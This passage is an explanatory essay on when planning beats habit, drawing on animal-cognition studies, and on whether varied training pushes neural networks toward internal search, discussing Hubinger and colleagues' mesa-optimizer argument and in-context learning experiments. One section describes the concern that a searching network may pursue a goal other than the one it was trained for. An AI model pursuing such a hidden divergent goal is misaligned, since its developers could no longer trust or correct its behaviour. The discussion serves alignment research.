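The researchers then had people play either the original game or the redesigned one, and analyzed data from 381 of them. The median weight on model-based control was 0.27 in the original game and 0.48 in the redesigned one. People who planned more earned more in the redesigned game (a correlation of 0.55) but not detectably more in the original (0.10). In a line fitted to the redesigned game's results, earnings rise from 0.58 points per trial with no planning to 1.25 with full planning, an increase of about 115%, not the 215% the paper reports.

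People may therefore plan more when it is worth the effort, as resource rationality predicts. Kool and colleagues acknowledge that the reliable spaceships or the possibility of losing points might alone have prompted planning. To plan in this game, a player only has to remember which ship goes to which planet, so even a weight of 1 would not show that someone compares long sequences of actions.

### How often does the world have to change?

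An invented example shows how the costs compare. An animal travels to a feeding site by a route with three junctions, each offering two ways to go, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible paths. A planner checks all eight before every trip. Each check costs 0.01, for a total of 0.08 per trip. An animal that follows a habit spends nothing on checking, but whenever the best path changes it loses 0.5 on each of the next 20 trips while it relearns, or 10 in all. If the best path changes every *N* trips, planning is better when

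0.08 × *N* < 10,

or when changes come more often than every 125 trips.

This assumes that the planner learns of each change immediately and that its model is correct. If it took 10 trips to discover a change, it would lose 5 each time, and changes would have to come more often than about every 62 trips for planning to do better than habit. A planner whose model stayed wrong could keep choosing a bad path indefinitely.

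The number of junctions matters even more. With five junctions there are 32 paths to check, and planning is better only if changes come more often than about every 31 trips. With six, checking costs 0.64 per trip, which is more than the habit loses on its worst trips, so planning before every trip never pays. (This holds the habit's losses constant, although a longer route would probably take longer to relearn.)

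An animal can also combine the two methods. If it planned once after each change and then repeated the path it had found, it would lose 0.08 per change instead of per trip. This beats either method alone, as long as the animal can tell when to plan again. It would still need a nervous system capable of planning, and the example leaves out that constitutive cost.

### Escaping from a predator

The best action sometimes changes from one moment to the next, as when an animal is trying to get past a predator. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) simulated this on a 15 × 15 grid. The prey had to reach a safe cell at least 14 moves away. The predator was on average 1.5 times as fast as the prey, and it chased the prey three-quarters of the time and moved at random otherwise.

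Before each move, a planning prey simulated its own possible moves and the predator's responses. Its planning depth depended on whether it could simulate 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 states. If all four directions are open, 5,000 states cover only about six moves, because there are 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences of six moves. Covering 14 moves would take about 268 million states.

The habit-based prey chose from a set of paths that had previously led the best planner to safety, favoring those that had worked well. Once it started on a path, it never deviated, wherever the predator went.

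In the first set of simulations, the grid was empty, like open water, and the prey could see between one and five cells ahead. More planning improved survival, especially for prey that could see further. But habit did about as well as the deepest planning at every visual range. The successful paths were nearly all alike and ran along the edges of the grid, so planning a new one each time had little benefit.

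In the second set, the prey could see any distance unless an obstacle was in the way. The researchers tested 20 random layouts at each of ten levels of clutter, measured by an entropy score from 0.0 to 0.9. Planning clearly beat habit only between 0.4 and 0.6, where roughly 8–15% of cells were blocked. There the prey could hide behind obstacles or lure the predator to one side, and the right move depended on what the predator had just done. The prey had nowhere to hide when there was less clutter and few routes to choose from when there was more.

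The planner also needed long sight to have an advantage over habit. When the researchers limited its vision to five cells or fewer in the layouts that had produced the most varied escapes, it survived less often, and its performance was no longer clearly different from that of a habit-based prey with long sight. The planner often had to guess where the predator was, and wrong guesses led to worse plans.

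Mugan and MacIver suggest that this kind of planning became useful after vertebrates moved onto land, where they could see about 100 times as far as in water. Patchy landscapes such as savannas would have favored it most. According to *A short natural history of mental time travels*, most things a fish can see are already within striking range, so a fast reflex is more useful to it than a plan. The simulations make this history plausible but don't test it, because nothing in them evolved.

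The simulations also favored planning. The prey had a complete map and an accurate model of the predator, and it could simulate 5,000 states without using any time or energy. The simulated habit was unusually rigid because it ignored the predator after the first step, whereas a real habit can depend on what the animal sees, such as "if the predator is on the left, go right". The results show that planning beats a fixed sequence of moves in patchy surroundings, but learned reactions might have closed some of the gap.

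Even there, the prey did not need to plan constantly. One version of the prey followed habits in poorly connected parts of the grid and planned only when it entered or crossed well-connected parts, where it had more routes to choose from. Its survival did not differ significantly from that of a prey that planned before every move.

### Near-optimal behavior without planning

Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016) argue in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* that associative learning is more powerful than is commonly thought. They model chaining, in which a situation that regularly comes before a reward becomes rewarding itself. Dog trainers rely on this when they pair a click with food and then use the click as a reward.

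The model stores two kinds of value. One is *v*, the value of an action in a given situation, and the other is *w*, the acquired value of the situation. After each action, both move toward the value of whatever came next:

change in *v* = learning rate × (inborn value of next situation + *w* of next situation − *v*)

change in *w* = learning rate × (inborn value of next situation + *w* of next situation − *w*).

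Suppose an animal picks up a tool, carries it to a box and uses it to get food worth 6. All learned values start at zero and the learning rate is 0.2. After the first success, being at the box with the tool is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The second time, picking up the tool leads to a situation already worth 1.2, so picking it up gains a value of 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, though it has never led directly to food. With practice, both values approach 6. Enquist and colleagues show that this process can bring behavior close to the best possible sequence without the animal simulating the future.

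Getting the first reward is the hard part. If an animal must choose the right one of ten actions four times in a row, and any mistake sends it back to the start, it would need about 10⁴ = 10,000 attempts when acting at random. A planner with a good model could make most of those attempts in its head.

Enquist and colleagues answer that animals rarely learn from scratch. A squirrel may find a nut that is already cracked, learn the last step from it, and then learn the earlier steps in reverse order. Inherited tendencies also help by limiting what the squirrel tries, mostly to turning, biting and prying. Halving the number of actions it tries cuts the number of possible four-step sequences to about 6%. They conclude that associative learning with this kind of help may be enough to explain how optimal behavior develops in most or all non-human animals.

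Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, applied the model to two well-known studies. In the first, by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call, bonobos and orangutans learned to get food with a tool. Later they chose between that tool and three useless objects, left the room, and could use their choice when they returned after an hour or more. In the second, by Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath, ravens chose a stone that worked a food box, or a bottle cap they could trade for food, and had to wait up to 17 hours to use it. In some tests they also had to pass up a small piece of food they could have eaten immediately.

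Lind gave 500 simulated animals the same sequence of training and tests that the real ravens and apes had received. The simulated animals chose the useful objects well above chance, and the simulated ravens passed up the small reward because the tool or bottle cap had acquired a higher value. As in the real experiments, the ravens succeeded more often than the apes. The ravens had practiced trading the cap 35 times and had learned beforehand that the other objects were useless, while the apes had practiced less and had not learned this about the other objects. When Lind removed the acquired value *w*, the simulated animals no longer learned to choose the useful objects.

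The model underestimated how well ravens did with the stone, perhaps because these hand-raised birds had a lot of earlier experience. It did worst on a condition that Mulcahy and Call had designed to rule out conditioning, in which apes got food for bringing the tool back without having to use it. The apes brought it back only 2 times in 16, fewer than the model predicted. Lind argues that the link between tool and reward was harder to learn in that condition, which also involved only a few animals.

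Lind shows only that associative learning could have produced most of these results. His model also leaves out birds that store food, such as scrub jays, whose apparent planning may depend on specialized memory. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* argues that association can't explain everything birds do, and cites chicks that, without any earlier experience, walk around a barrier to reach an object. This is evidence of an inherited ability, but not necessarily of planning.

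### From flexible behavior to internal search

An animal can prepare for tomorrow, resist a small reward and carry out a long sequence of actions without comparing possible futures, so none of these behaviors is good evidence of internal search. Lind's simulated ravens even meet Osvath and Kabadayi's definition of flexible planning, which requires an animal to make decisions about a future it can't currently perceive, in an area where it has no inherited predisposition.

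Devaluation is a better test because it changes how much an animal values an outcome without letting it practice again. After learning to trade bottle caps for a food, a raven could come to dislike that food in a setting without caps. If it then stopped choosing the cap on the first trial, a stored value for the cap could not easily explain the change. Lind similarly recommends testing animals without rewards, so that they can't learn during the test.

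Moderately trained rats pass a test of this kind, which is evidence against the view that stored values explain all animal behavior. But to pass, a rat only has to connect the lever with the pellet and the pellet with its current value. It doesn't have to generate and compare several plans, so passing shows that the rat represents an outcome but not that it searches widely.

Selection for flexible behavior thus doesn't necessarily favor internal search, because an animal gains nothing from the ability to plan if learned habits do as well. Planning should have its clearest advantage when mistakes are too dangerous to learn from. An animal can correct a habit after 20 bad trips to a feeding site, but it may not survive one bad move near a predator.

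## Why might more varied training push an AI system toward internal search?

Planning can work better than habit when the best action keeps changing, and a similar argument applies to neural networks. The training process can build a good response to each kind of situation into the network if there are only a few kinds, but if there are a great many, it may work better to build in one procedure that works out a response as each situation arises.

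Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues set out this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which introduced the term mesa-optimizer. They were concerned that a network that searches might have a different goal from the one its programmers trained it for. In their example, an AI system learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. A system that had learned to seek red things would do just as well in these mazes, but would fail in one with blue doors. Their reasons for expecting search were theoretical, and they thought it would mainly arise in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

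### Tuning during training or searching on the spot

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the remaining options, so ten bits narrow about 1,000 options to one. They suppose that any given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. Those bits can come from the training process, or base optimizer, when it selects a network whose responses are already well tuned, or from the network when it selects among actions as it runs.

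Tic-tac-toe needs no search at runtime, because simple rules are enough for perfect play. Chess has far too many positions for such rules, and the best programs of the time combined learned heuristics with a tree search that programmers had written. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search.

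Their model has four quantities:

- *N* is the number of different situations, or instances, in the environment. Each needs a completely distinct policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions.
- *P* is the number of bits of optimization that the training process can supply, which is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- *x* is the number of bits that the network adds by searching in each instance.
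- *f*(*x*) is the number of bits of training it takes to build a network that can search this well.

After building the search, the training process has *P* − *f*(*x*) bits left for tuning, which it must divide among *N* instances. It does not have to divide the search, because the network can apply all of it to whichever instance it is in. The total for each instance is therefore

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

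A small increase in *x* adds the same amount to the second term and takes *f*′(*x*)/*N* times that amount from the first, where *f*′(*x*) is the rate at which *f* rises. If the best *x* is above zero and does not use up the whole training budget, the gain and the loss must balance there, so

*f*′(*x*) = *N*.

This gives a maximum if each further bit of search takes more training than the last. In that case, *f*′ rises with *x*, and a larger *N* means a larger *x*.

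Suppose, for illustration, that *P* = 2,000 and *f*(*x*) = 5*x*². Then *f*′(*x*) = 10*x*, and the best *x* is *N*/10.

| Instances (*N*) | Search per instance (*x*) | Training spent on search (*f*(*x*)) | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 199.5 | 200.5 | 200 |
| 100 | 10 | 500 | 15 | 25 | 20 |
| 200 | 20 | 2,000 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

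With ten instances, search adds only half a bit to a total of 200, so a training process that never found it would lose little. With 200 instances, search doubles the total. Beyond 200 instances, *x* stays at 20 because the whole training budget already goes into building the search.

Longer training does not have the same effect as more varied training. *P* does not appear in *f*′(*x*) = *N*, so ten times as much training on the same 100 instances would leave *x* at 10 and raise the tuning per instance from 15 bits to 195, and the network would rely on its heuristics for almost everything. Extra training leads to more search only when a lack of training was limiting the search.

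### What if the instances have something in common?

The model's conclusion depends heavily on assuming that every instance needs its own policy. If 200 instances share ten policies, the effective *N* is 10, and the best *x* falls from 20 back to 1. (This ignores the work of recognizing which policy applies.) Hubinger and colleagues admit that *N* is somewhat vague. For example, it is unclear whether *N* is larger for an environment with fixed broad features and random details or for one whose instances fall into two groups, each made up of similar instances. Counting the examples in a training set therefore does not measure its diversity, which complicates experiments on the subject.

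Even partial overlap greatly reduces the benefit of search. Suppose a tenth of the tuning is useful in every instance, and training has to divide only the rest among the instances. With 200 instances, each bit of tuning adds 0.1 + 0.9/200 = 0.1045 bits to every instance, compared with 0.005 in the original model. The best *x* is then just under 1, and it would never exceed 1 with any number of instances.

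The argument also assumes that building a search takes as much training in a narrow environment as in a varied one. Hubinger and colleagues reason that search is a general procedure that looks much the same wherever a network uses it. When they posted the argument online, one commenter objected that efficient search depends on knowledge of the particular problem. Some problems that are very hard in general become easy when they have the right structure, but a search has to be built to exploit that structure. A member of the team conceded that *f*(*x*) would vary somewhat, but thought that environments differ mostly in how much optimization they need.

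The disagreement matters because variety could turn out to have no effect. Suppose the training needed to build a search is proportional to the number of instances, *N*, so that *f*(*x*) = 0.05 × *N* × *x*², which matches the earlier example at *N* = 100. Then *f*′(*x*) = 0.1 × *N* × *x*, and setting this equal to *N* gives *x* = 10 whether there are 10, 100 or 200 instances.

The commenter also doubted that search generalizes as well as the argument requires. Search works in a new situation only if the network can tell which actions are available, where they lead and how good the results are. Chess programs have exact rules for this, but a network may have a poor model of an unfamiliar environment.

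### What if searching has a cost?

The original formula also leaves out the operating cost of search. Suppose each bit of search uses time or energy worth *k* bits of performance. The quantity to maximize becomes

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x* − *kx*,

and the optimum moves to *f*′(*x*) = *N*(1 − *k*). With *k* = 0.5, the best *x* in the table falls by half, to 0.5, 5 and 10. If *k* is 1 or more, the network should not search at all, however varied its environment is.

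A constant penalty per bit is too low for a search that tests candidates one by one, because each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. Ten bits take about 1,000 tests, and 20 bits about a million. If each test carries a penalty of a thousandth of a bit, the best *x* for 200 instances is about 9.6 instead of 20, and no amount of variety could raise it above about 10.5. Whether varied training leads to extensive search therefore depends partly on whether networks can learn to search without testing so many candidates.

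The model also depends on the assumption that training finds the best *x*. But gradient descent, the standard training method, works in small steps. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance, so there may be no gradual path from heuristics to search. Some simulated animals similarly gained nothing from learning at first.

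### Search as a short description of a long policy

Hubinger and colleagues' second argument is that search can be a simple way to produce complicated behavior. Training tends to favor simple solutions, but some tasks require a complicated policy for good performance. A network can meet both demands by storing a short procedure for finding the right actions instead of the actions themselves. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about risks from AI, Hubinger gave both reasons for expecting networks to learn search: it generalizes well and is a relatively simple procedure.

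Their example is a long and complicated maze. If the route passes 3,000 junctions with two ways to go at each, a list of the correct turns takes 3,000 bits. A 2,000-bit program that can solve any maze is shorter than that list, even if training includes only this one maze. If the mazes have just 100 junctions each, the program is shorter once there are more than 20 of them. Variety across mazes thus strengthens the argument but is not essential to it. The argument does require a structure that stays the same while the details vary. A network trained to classify random noise would have no such structure to exploit and could only memorize.

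The program may be short, but it is slower than the list because it has to explore dead ends. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect that penalizing description length would favor search, while penalizing running time would favor heuristics worked out during training instead of search. They conjecture that the smallest circuit (a fixed arrangement of simple logical operations) that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer.

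Hubinger later argued, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, that varied tasks could defeat even this kind of penalty. A circuit that stores every answer has to grow with the number of problems, whereas a learning procedure does about the same amount of work on each one. With enough problems, the smallest circuit might therefore be one that learns or searches for a policy and then runs it. A commenter objected that the smallest circuit might instead combine very good heuristics with a way of choosing among them.

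### Does gradient descent favor short programs?

Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, objects that the compression argument leaves out how much computation a program uses. The shortest program for sorting a list is probably one that shuffles it at random until it is in order. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, so sorting them this way would take millions of shuffles on average. People like short programs because they are easy to write and understand, and computer time is usually cheap. Vendrov thinks this preference has made search seem a more natural outcome of training than it is.

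Engineers fix the amount of computation a neural network can use before they train it. Vendrov gives the example of a network limited to 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step. Gradient descent adjusts the network's settings toward the best approximate answer within those limits. Any computation the network uses for search can't be used to run a better policy directly.

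Suppose evaluating one plan takes a million operations per step. A network of this size could evaluate 100 plans at once, but that would use all of its computation, and choosing one of the 100 provides at most 6.6 bits of selection. The network could instead make a single judgment using 100 times as much computation as each evaluation. Search is better only if choosing among 100 less careful evaluations beats one much more careful judgment, and the length of the two programs doesn't determine whether it does.

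Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as mazes that change at random. If there are no good shortcuts, search takes little or no more computation than the alternatives, and a preference for simplicity could be enough to favor it. He also accepts that natural selection favors short descriptions because the genome is limited in size.

The comments on Hubinger and colleagues' online post include an extreme example of such a task. A player starts with a random string of characters and ten times adds either an A or a B. After each choice, a standard function called SHA-256 scrambles the string. The player wins if the final string, written in binary, begins with a 1. Nobody knows a shortcut for predicting the result, so any rule of thumb wins about half the time. A player who could calculate the results of ten different sequences before choosing one would win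 more than 99.9% of the time. The commenter proposed the game in response to a claim that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance. The person who made the claim then limited it to "realistic" tasks, but did not know how to define them.

### Searching without testing every plan

John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, replied to Vendrov that search need not be so wasteful. Suppose someone is planning a trip to the grocery store, her calendar is nearly full, and there are stores everywhere. She first finds a free time and then picks a store near where she will be, rather than listing every possible trip. With 30 possible times and 12 stores, she has to check at most 30 + 12 = 42 things to pick one of 360 plans, which is about 8.5 bits of selection.

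Her method is an example of problem relaxation, in which a planner ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses that solution to guide its work on the full problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls makes a straight line the shortest route, so the path-finding algorithm A* first explores directions that reduce the straight-line distance to the exit. Problem relaxation is a general way to produce heuristics, so a network that learned it would not need a separate set of heuristics for every task. Wentworth adds that many heuristics depend on the environment but not on the goal. For example, someone with little free time should check her calendar first, whether she is planning a vacation or a meeting.

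He also argues that search is worth reusing because it is recursive: one search often contains smaller ones. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a person can look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from there to Seattle. A procedure that accepts any start and destination can handle all three problems, so a network could store it once and use it repeatedly. Training could therefore favor a procedure that works for many goals, even if the network has only one final goal.

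Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Wentworth's post, suggested a more direct reason. If new situations keep arising and failure is fatal, selection favors generality because it works, whether or not it is simpler. Wentworth agreed that this point was important and that he had missed it. For an AI system, the closest parallel is training that seldom repeats an example, so memorized answers are of little use. But heuristics can also generalize to new examples, so this pressure does not specifically favor search.

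Vendrov agreed that problem relaxation was a strong argument and wrote that it had made him substantially more inclined to expect networks to learn algorithms like A*. But he thought the argument from recursion applied only to recurrent networks, which can use the same part of the network many times. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, pass information through a fixed series of layers. According to *Searching for Search*, an essay from November 2022, this limits the number of steps a transformer can take before each output. It also means that a transformer has to learn a separate copy of a procedure for each layer that uses it. If a search needs the same evaluation at five successive stages, the network has to store the evaluation five times, which makes the search's description longer.

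These limits apply to a single pass through the network. A language model that writes out its reasoning runs the network again for each piece of text and can refer to what it has already written, so it can carry out much longer procedures. Hubinger and colleagues expected that the ability to save and recall intermediate results would make search more likely.

Vendrov still rejected the compression argument. In Wentworth's version, a compact policy leaves more of the network's settings free to vary, so training is more likely to find it. For example, in a network with 100 on-off settings, a policy that fixes 60 of them can occur in 2⁴⁰ configurations, while a policy that fixes 70 can occur in only 2³⁰, about a thousandth as many.

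Vendrov replied that training usually favors a small sum of squared weights, which is not the same as a short description. For example, a network could double a number with one connection of weight 2, for a sum of squares of 4, or with two parallel connections of weight 1, for a sum of 2. This preference would therefore favor the design with more connections. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, had mathematical results suggesting that the two preferences may be roughly equivalent in large networks. Vendrov said this would change his mind if true, but Bushnaq offered only an informal summary.

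### Two meanings of "search"

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as search. Vendrov calls a process search if it evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best, and he considers it more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. He takes this idea from Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, which distinguishes this kind of selection from control. A heat-seeking missile is a controller because it follows one path and corrects it using feedback, without trying out alternatives. Wentworth's definition depends on what a process can do, not how it does it. He calls a process general-purpose search if it can take in a wide range of problems or goals and return a plan for each.

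The woman planning her grocery trip is searching by Wentworth's definition, but Vendrov would call her reasoning "not very search-like" because people typically consider at most a few dozen possibilities directly. Some readers found Wentworth's definition too broad. One pointed out that it seems to cover solving a set of equations by a standard formula, which involves no candidates.

Both could therefore be right about what training produces. Varied training might produce a network that solves many kinds of problems, as Wentworth expects, but relies mostly on abstractions and heuristics and seldom compares whole plans. This would support the claim that variety favors general methods, but not the narrower claim that it favors comparing many candidates. *Searching for Search* adds that a network might search among constraints, such as the threats in a chess position, without ever representing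 a complete plan, which would make its search hard to recognize.

Neither definition settles whether the network would have an explicit goal. Vendrov notes that his objection applies only to search, so gradient descent could still favor networks that represent a desired outcome and steer toward it, as a thermostat does with temperature. A network could also have broad abilities without a single clear goal. The commenter who defended heuristics thought this plausible because people seem to change their goals. For example, someone who wanted a family might decide to devote her life to public service. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a network that searches will have a coherent objective, but they consider it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

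## Does more varied training replace memorized solutions with general ones?

Hubinger and colleagues' model predicts that a network will rely more on a general method as it trains on more distinct situations. Researchers have tested part of this idea in small transformers by varying the number of training tasks and checking how the networks handle new ones. The tests use in-context learning, a trained network's ability to improve at a task from examples in its input while its settings stay fixed. For example, a language model that reads a few English words with their French translations can often translate the next word. Training corresponds to selection over generations, and the input to one individual's experience.

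### Known tasks and new ones

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used a problem with known best solutions. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. Each example had eight random numbers and a target, which was the weighted sum of those numbers plus some noise. The network was given up to 16 examples of one task and predicted each target from the examples before it. The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks at random before training. They generated new examples throughout training, so the network could memorize the tasks but not the answers.

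They compared the network with two reference solutions:

- The **memorizing solution** is the best one for a predictor that will only meet the training tasks. It checks how well each training task fits the examples so far, then averages the tasks' weights. Each task's share in the average is proportional to exp(−*E*/2*σ*²), where *E* is the task's total squared error and *σ*² is the variance of the noise.
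- The **general solution** is the best one for any task from the distribution that the training tasks came from. It is ridge regression, the method that Parpart and colleagues used to analyze heuristics, with the penalty *θ* equal to *σ*².

Suppose each task has only one weight, the training tasks have weights of 1 and 3, and *σ*² is 0.25, as in the experiment. For a new task with a weight of 1.8 and the examples (1, 1.8) and (2, 3.6), the memorizing solution estimates almost exactly 1, the closer training weight, while ridge regression estimates 1.71. But for a familiar task with a weight of 1 and only the example (1, 1), the memorizing solution again estimates 1 and ridge regression estimates 0.8. Memorizing works better on familiar tasks because it needs fewer examples.

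Both solutions adapt to the input, so the difference between them is closer to Potts's distinction between plastic and versatile animals than to the distinction between a fixed rule and learning.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network closely matched the memorizing solution and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the memorizing solution would have. To find a threshold, Raventós and colleagues kept the number of tasks fixed and added more examples of each. The extra training made the network more like ridge regression if the number of tasks was above a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ (16,384 and 32,768), and less like it if the number was below. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

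Louis Kirsch and colleagues had shown a similar effect of task diversity in 2022, using scrambled images of handwritten digits. The regression experiment added a comparison with the best possible solutions. When trained on more than 64 tasks, the network did worse on those tasks than the memorizing solution would have done. It became general even though training selected only for the score on those tasks.

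Imprecise memorization doesn't seem to explain this. Raventós and colleagues tested a version of the memorizing solution that blurred each training task into a range of similar ones, and even with the best amount of blurring, it did worse than the network on new tasks. The network also didn't need examples from every region of the space of possible tasks. When the researchers doubled the number of weights per task to 16 and then to 32, the threshold number of training tasks only roughly doubled each time, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights.

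These thresholds can't be converted into a number for language models because, as Raventós and colleagues note, it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks, let alone count them.

### Out of room or out of time?

One possible explanation is that the network runs out of capacity to memorize. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, tested this with a one-layer transformer. They created a set of items, each a random list of 63 numbers, and gave each item one of two labels at random. The network saw 100 labeled items and then an unlabeled copy of one of them, whose label it had to predict. It could memorize every item's label, or it could find the matching item in the input and copy its label, which, unlike memorizing, also works for new items.

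Networks switched from memorizing to copying at about 10,000 item-label pairs, but the part of the network that memorizes showed no sign of reaching a limit with sets of up to 50,000 pairs. Nguyen and Reddy therefore explain the switch as a race between two largely independent circuits. The copying circuit takes about the same time to form however many pairs there are. Memorization time grows in proportion to the number of pairs raised to the power 0.7, so ten times as many pairs take about five times as long to memorize. Each circuit learns from the errors that remain, so whichever forms first leaves the other little to learn from.

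The theory also predicts that longer inputs delay copying, so the threshold should grow in proportion to the input length to the power 1.43. The measured power was 1.41. Near the threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting settings usually ended up either memorizing or copying, with few in between.

Learning to copy also depended on a quirk of the data. With random labels, the more common label in an input was slightly more likely to be the right answer. Using the labels in the input therefore helped the network even before it could find the matching item. When every input had exactly 50 of each label, this benefit disappeared and many more networks failed to learn to copy. Even a procedure as simple as copying can therefore lack a gradual learning path, as Hubinger and colleagues thought search might.

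Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, tested the competition between memorized and general solutions more directly. Their two-layer transformer predicted the next state in sequences from ten-state Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. In the general solution, a circuit called an induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next. In the memorizing solution, the network condenses the sequence into a summary that identifies the chain, then retrieves that chain's stored probabilities. When the researchers replaced the summary with one from a different chain's sequence, the network made predictions for that other chain.

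The general circuit began to prevail over memorization at about 94 chains. Slowing only that circuit's training roughly doubled this threshold, even though the network's capacity was unchanged. Speeding up memorization, by giving the network the identity of each chain, raised the threshold about tenfold. Because the researchers changed the learning speeds directly, these results are stronger evidence of a race between the two solutions than a correlation between speed and outcome would be.

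### Simplicity against accuracy

A race explains which solution forms first. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) propose in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that the one that works on new tasks often forms quickly because training initially favors simpler solutions. They studied regression, a classification task like Nguyen and Reddy's, and a task in which the network estimates the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws.

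Their model treats training as a gradual accumulation of evidence for one solution over the other. After *N* training steps,

log-odds of memorizing = *γ* × *N*^(1−*α*) × (accuracy advantage) − (complexity disadvantage).

The memorizing solution's accuracy advantage is how much lower its average error on the training tasks is than the general solution's. Its complexity disadvantage is how much more information it takes to describe. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each solution needs. The memorizing solution has to store every task, so it becomes more complex as tasks are added, whereas the general solution does not. The constants *α* and *γ*, and a third constant that scales complexity, have to be fitted to the networks' behavior.

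Across 72 combinations of conditions, each with 11 training runs, the model explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' regression predictions, and it did about as well on the other tasks. It did less well in three of the classification conditions, where the researchers had to multiply the size of the general solution's code by five, so compressed size is an imperfect measure of how simple a solution is for a transformer.

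This account is compatible with a race between solutions, because training may also find simpler solutions sooner. Wurgaft and colleagues say that their model does not describe the mechanism inside the network. The model also accounts for wider networks memorizing more, since the fitted penalty for complexity was smaller in them. Similarly, Raventós and colleagues found that making their small network wider or deeper raised its threshold. In these experiments, bigger networks needed more varied training to become general.

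### Why a general solution can disappear

A network can learn a general solution and then lose it with further training on the same tasks. In Wurgaft and colleagues' model, this happens because the memorized solution's greater complexity counts against it by a fixed amount, while the evidence for its accuracy keeps growing.

Suppose *α* is 0.5, the complexity disadvantage is 10, and *γ* times the accuracy advantage is 0.1. The two sides balance when 0.1 × √*N* = 10, so the network switches to memorizing after 10,000 steps. Now suppose that adding tasks doubles the complexity disadvantage to 20. Suppose it also halves the accuracy advantage, because a larger set of training tasks better represents the full range of tasks. The network then switches after 160,000 steps, 16 times as many. If the two solutions made almost the same predictions, the network might never switch in practice.

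Nguyen and Reddy identify one way the general copying circuit can fade. Memorization slows sharply once copying works, but it doesn't stop. Engineers often add a penalty on large weights during training, so keeping a circuit always incurs some penalty. As memorization removes the remaining errors, copying contributes too little to offset this penalty, and the copying circuit shrinks. In their model, the copying circuit faded only when it was penalized.

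Gibson and colleagues found evidence of a second threshold, above which the general solution should last.

| Number of training chains | Solution that forms first | Solution after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorizing | Memorizing |
| About 94 to 7,000 | General | Memorizing |
| More than about 7,000 | General | General |

They think limited capacity probably sets the upper threshold. In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns the summary into predictions lowered the threshold tenfold. Speed and capacity could therefore both matter, at different levels of task diversity. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation from how long the general solution lasted with fewer chains, and another method gave about 5,000.

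Researchers disagree about whether the general solution also lasts in regression. Raventós and colleagues trained their small network for four times as long and found that, above its threshold, it kept getting closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that a network can approach both solutions at once. For example, its distance from the general solution might fall from 2 to 1.8 while its distance from the memorizing solution falls from 5 to 4. It would still be closer to the general solution, but the difference between the two distances would have shrunk from 3 to 2.2. Wurgaft and colleagues saw this pattern in their own regression networks and infer that the networks would probably memorize eventually.

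This challenges the prediction that generalization is permanent, but not the finding that the network gets closer to ridge regression. The examples that Wurgaft and colleagues highlight also used only 256 or 512 training tasks, far fewer than either of Raventós and colleagues' thresholds, although the two groups used different networks and training.

### When learning takes too long to repay

These experiments gave the networks their examples, but an agent that must gather its own information may lose rewards while doing so. When it does, varied training can produce a fixed rule even though the right action differs between episodes.

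In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) showed this with recurrent networks, which can carry information from one step to the next without changing their weights. Building on Stephens's work, they varied how uncertain the environment was, how long the right action took to learn, and how long each episode, or "lifetime", was.

In their simplest task, a network chose repeatedly between two options. One always paid 0. The other had an average payoff that stayed the same within a lifetime but varied between lifetimes around a mean of −1. Individual payoffs also varied randomly around that average, so one try might not be enough to judge the option. If an agent spends the first *n* of its *T* choices trying the uncertain option and then picks whichever looks better, its expected total is

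−*n* + (*T* − *n*) × (expected payoff per choice after exploring).

Each try loses 1 on average, and the remaining choices have to make up the loss. The table gives the shortest lifetime in which exploring is worthwhile, assuming for simplicity that the agent knows the option's true average after either one or ten tries.

| Standard deviation of the average payoff between lifetimes | Chance that the uncertain option is better | One try is enough | Ten tries are needed |
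|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 237 choices | 2,366 choices |
| 1 | 16% | 14 choices | 131 choices |
| 2 | 31% | 4 choices | 36 choices |

There are therefore two reasons not to learn. In the top row, the safe option is nearly always better, so there is little to learn. In the bottom row, the uncertain option is better in almost a third of lifetimes, often by a large amount. But an agent that needs ten tries to learn which option is better, and has only 30 choices in total, should still always take the safe option, because too few choices would remain for it to benefit from what it learned.

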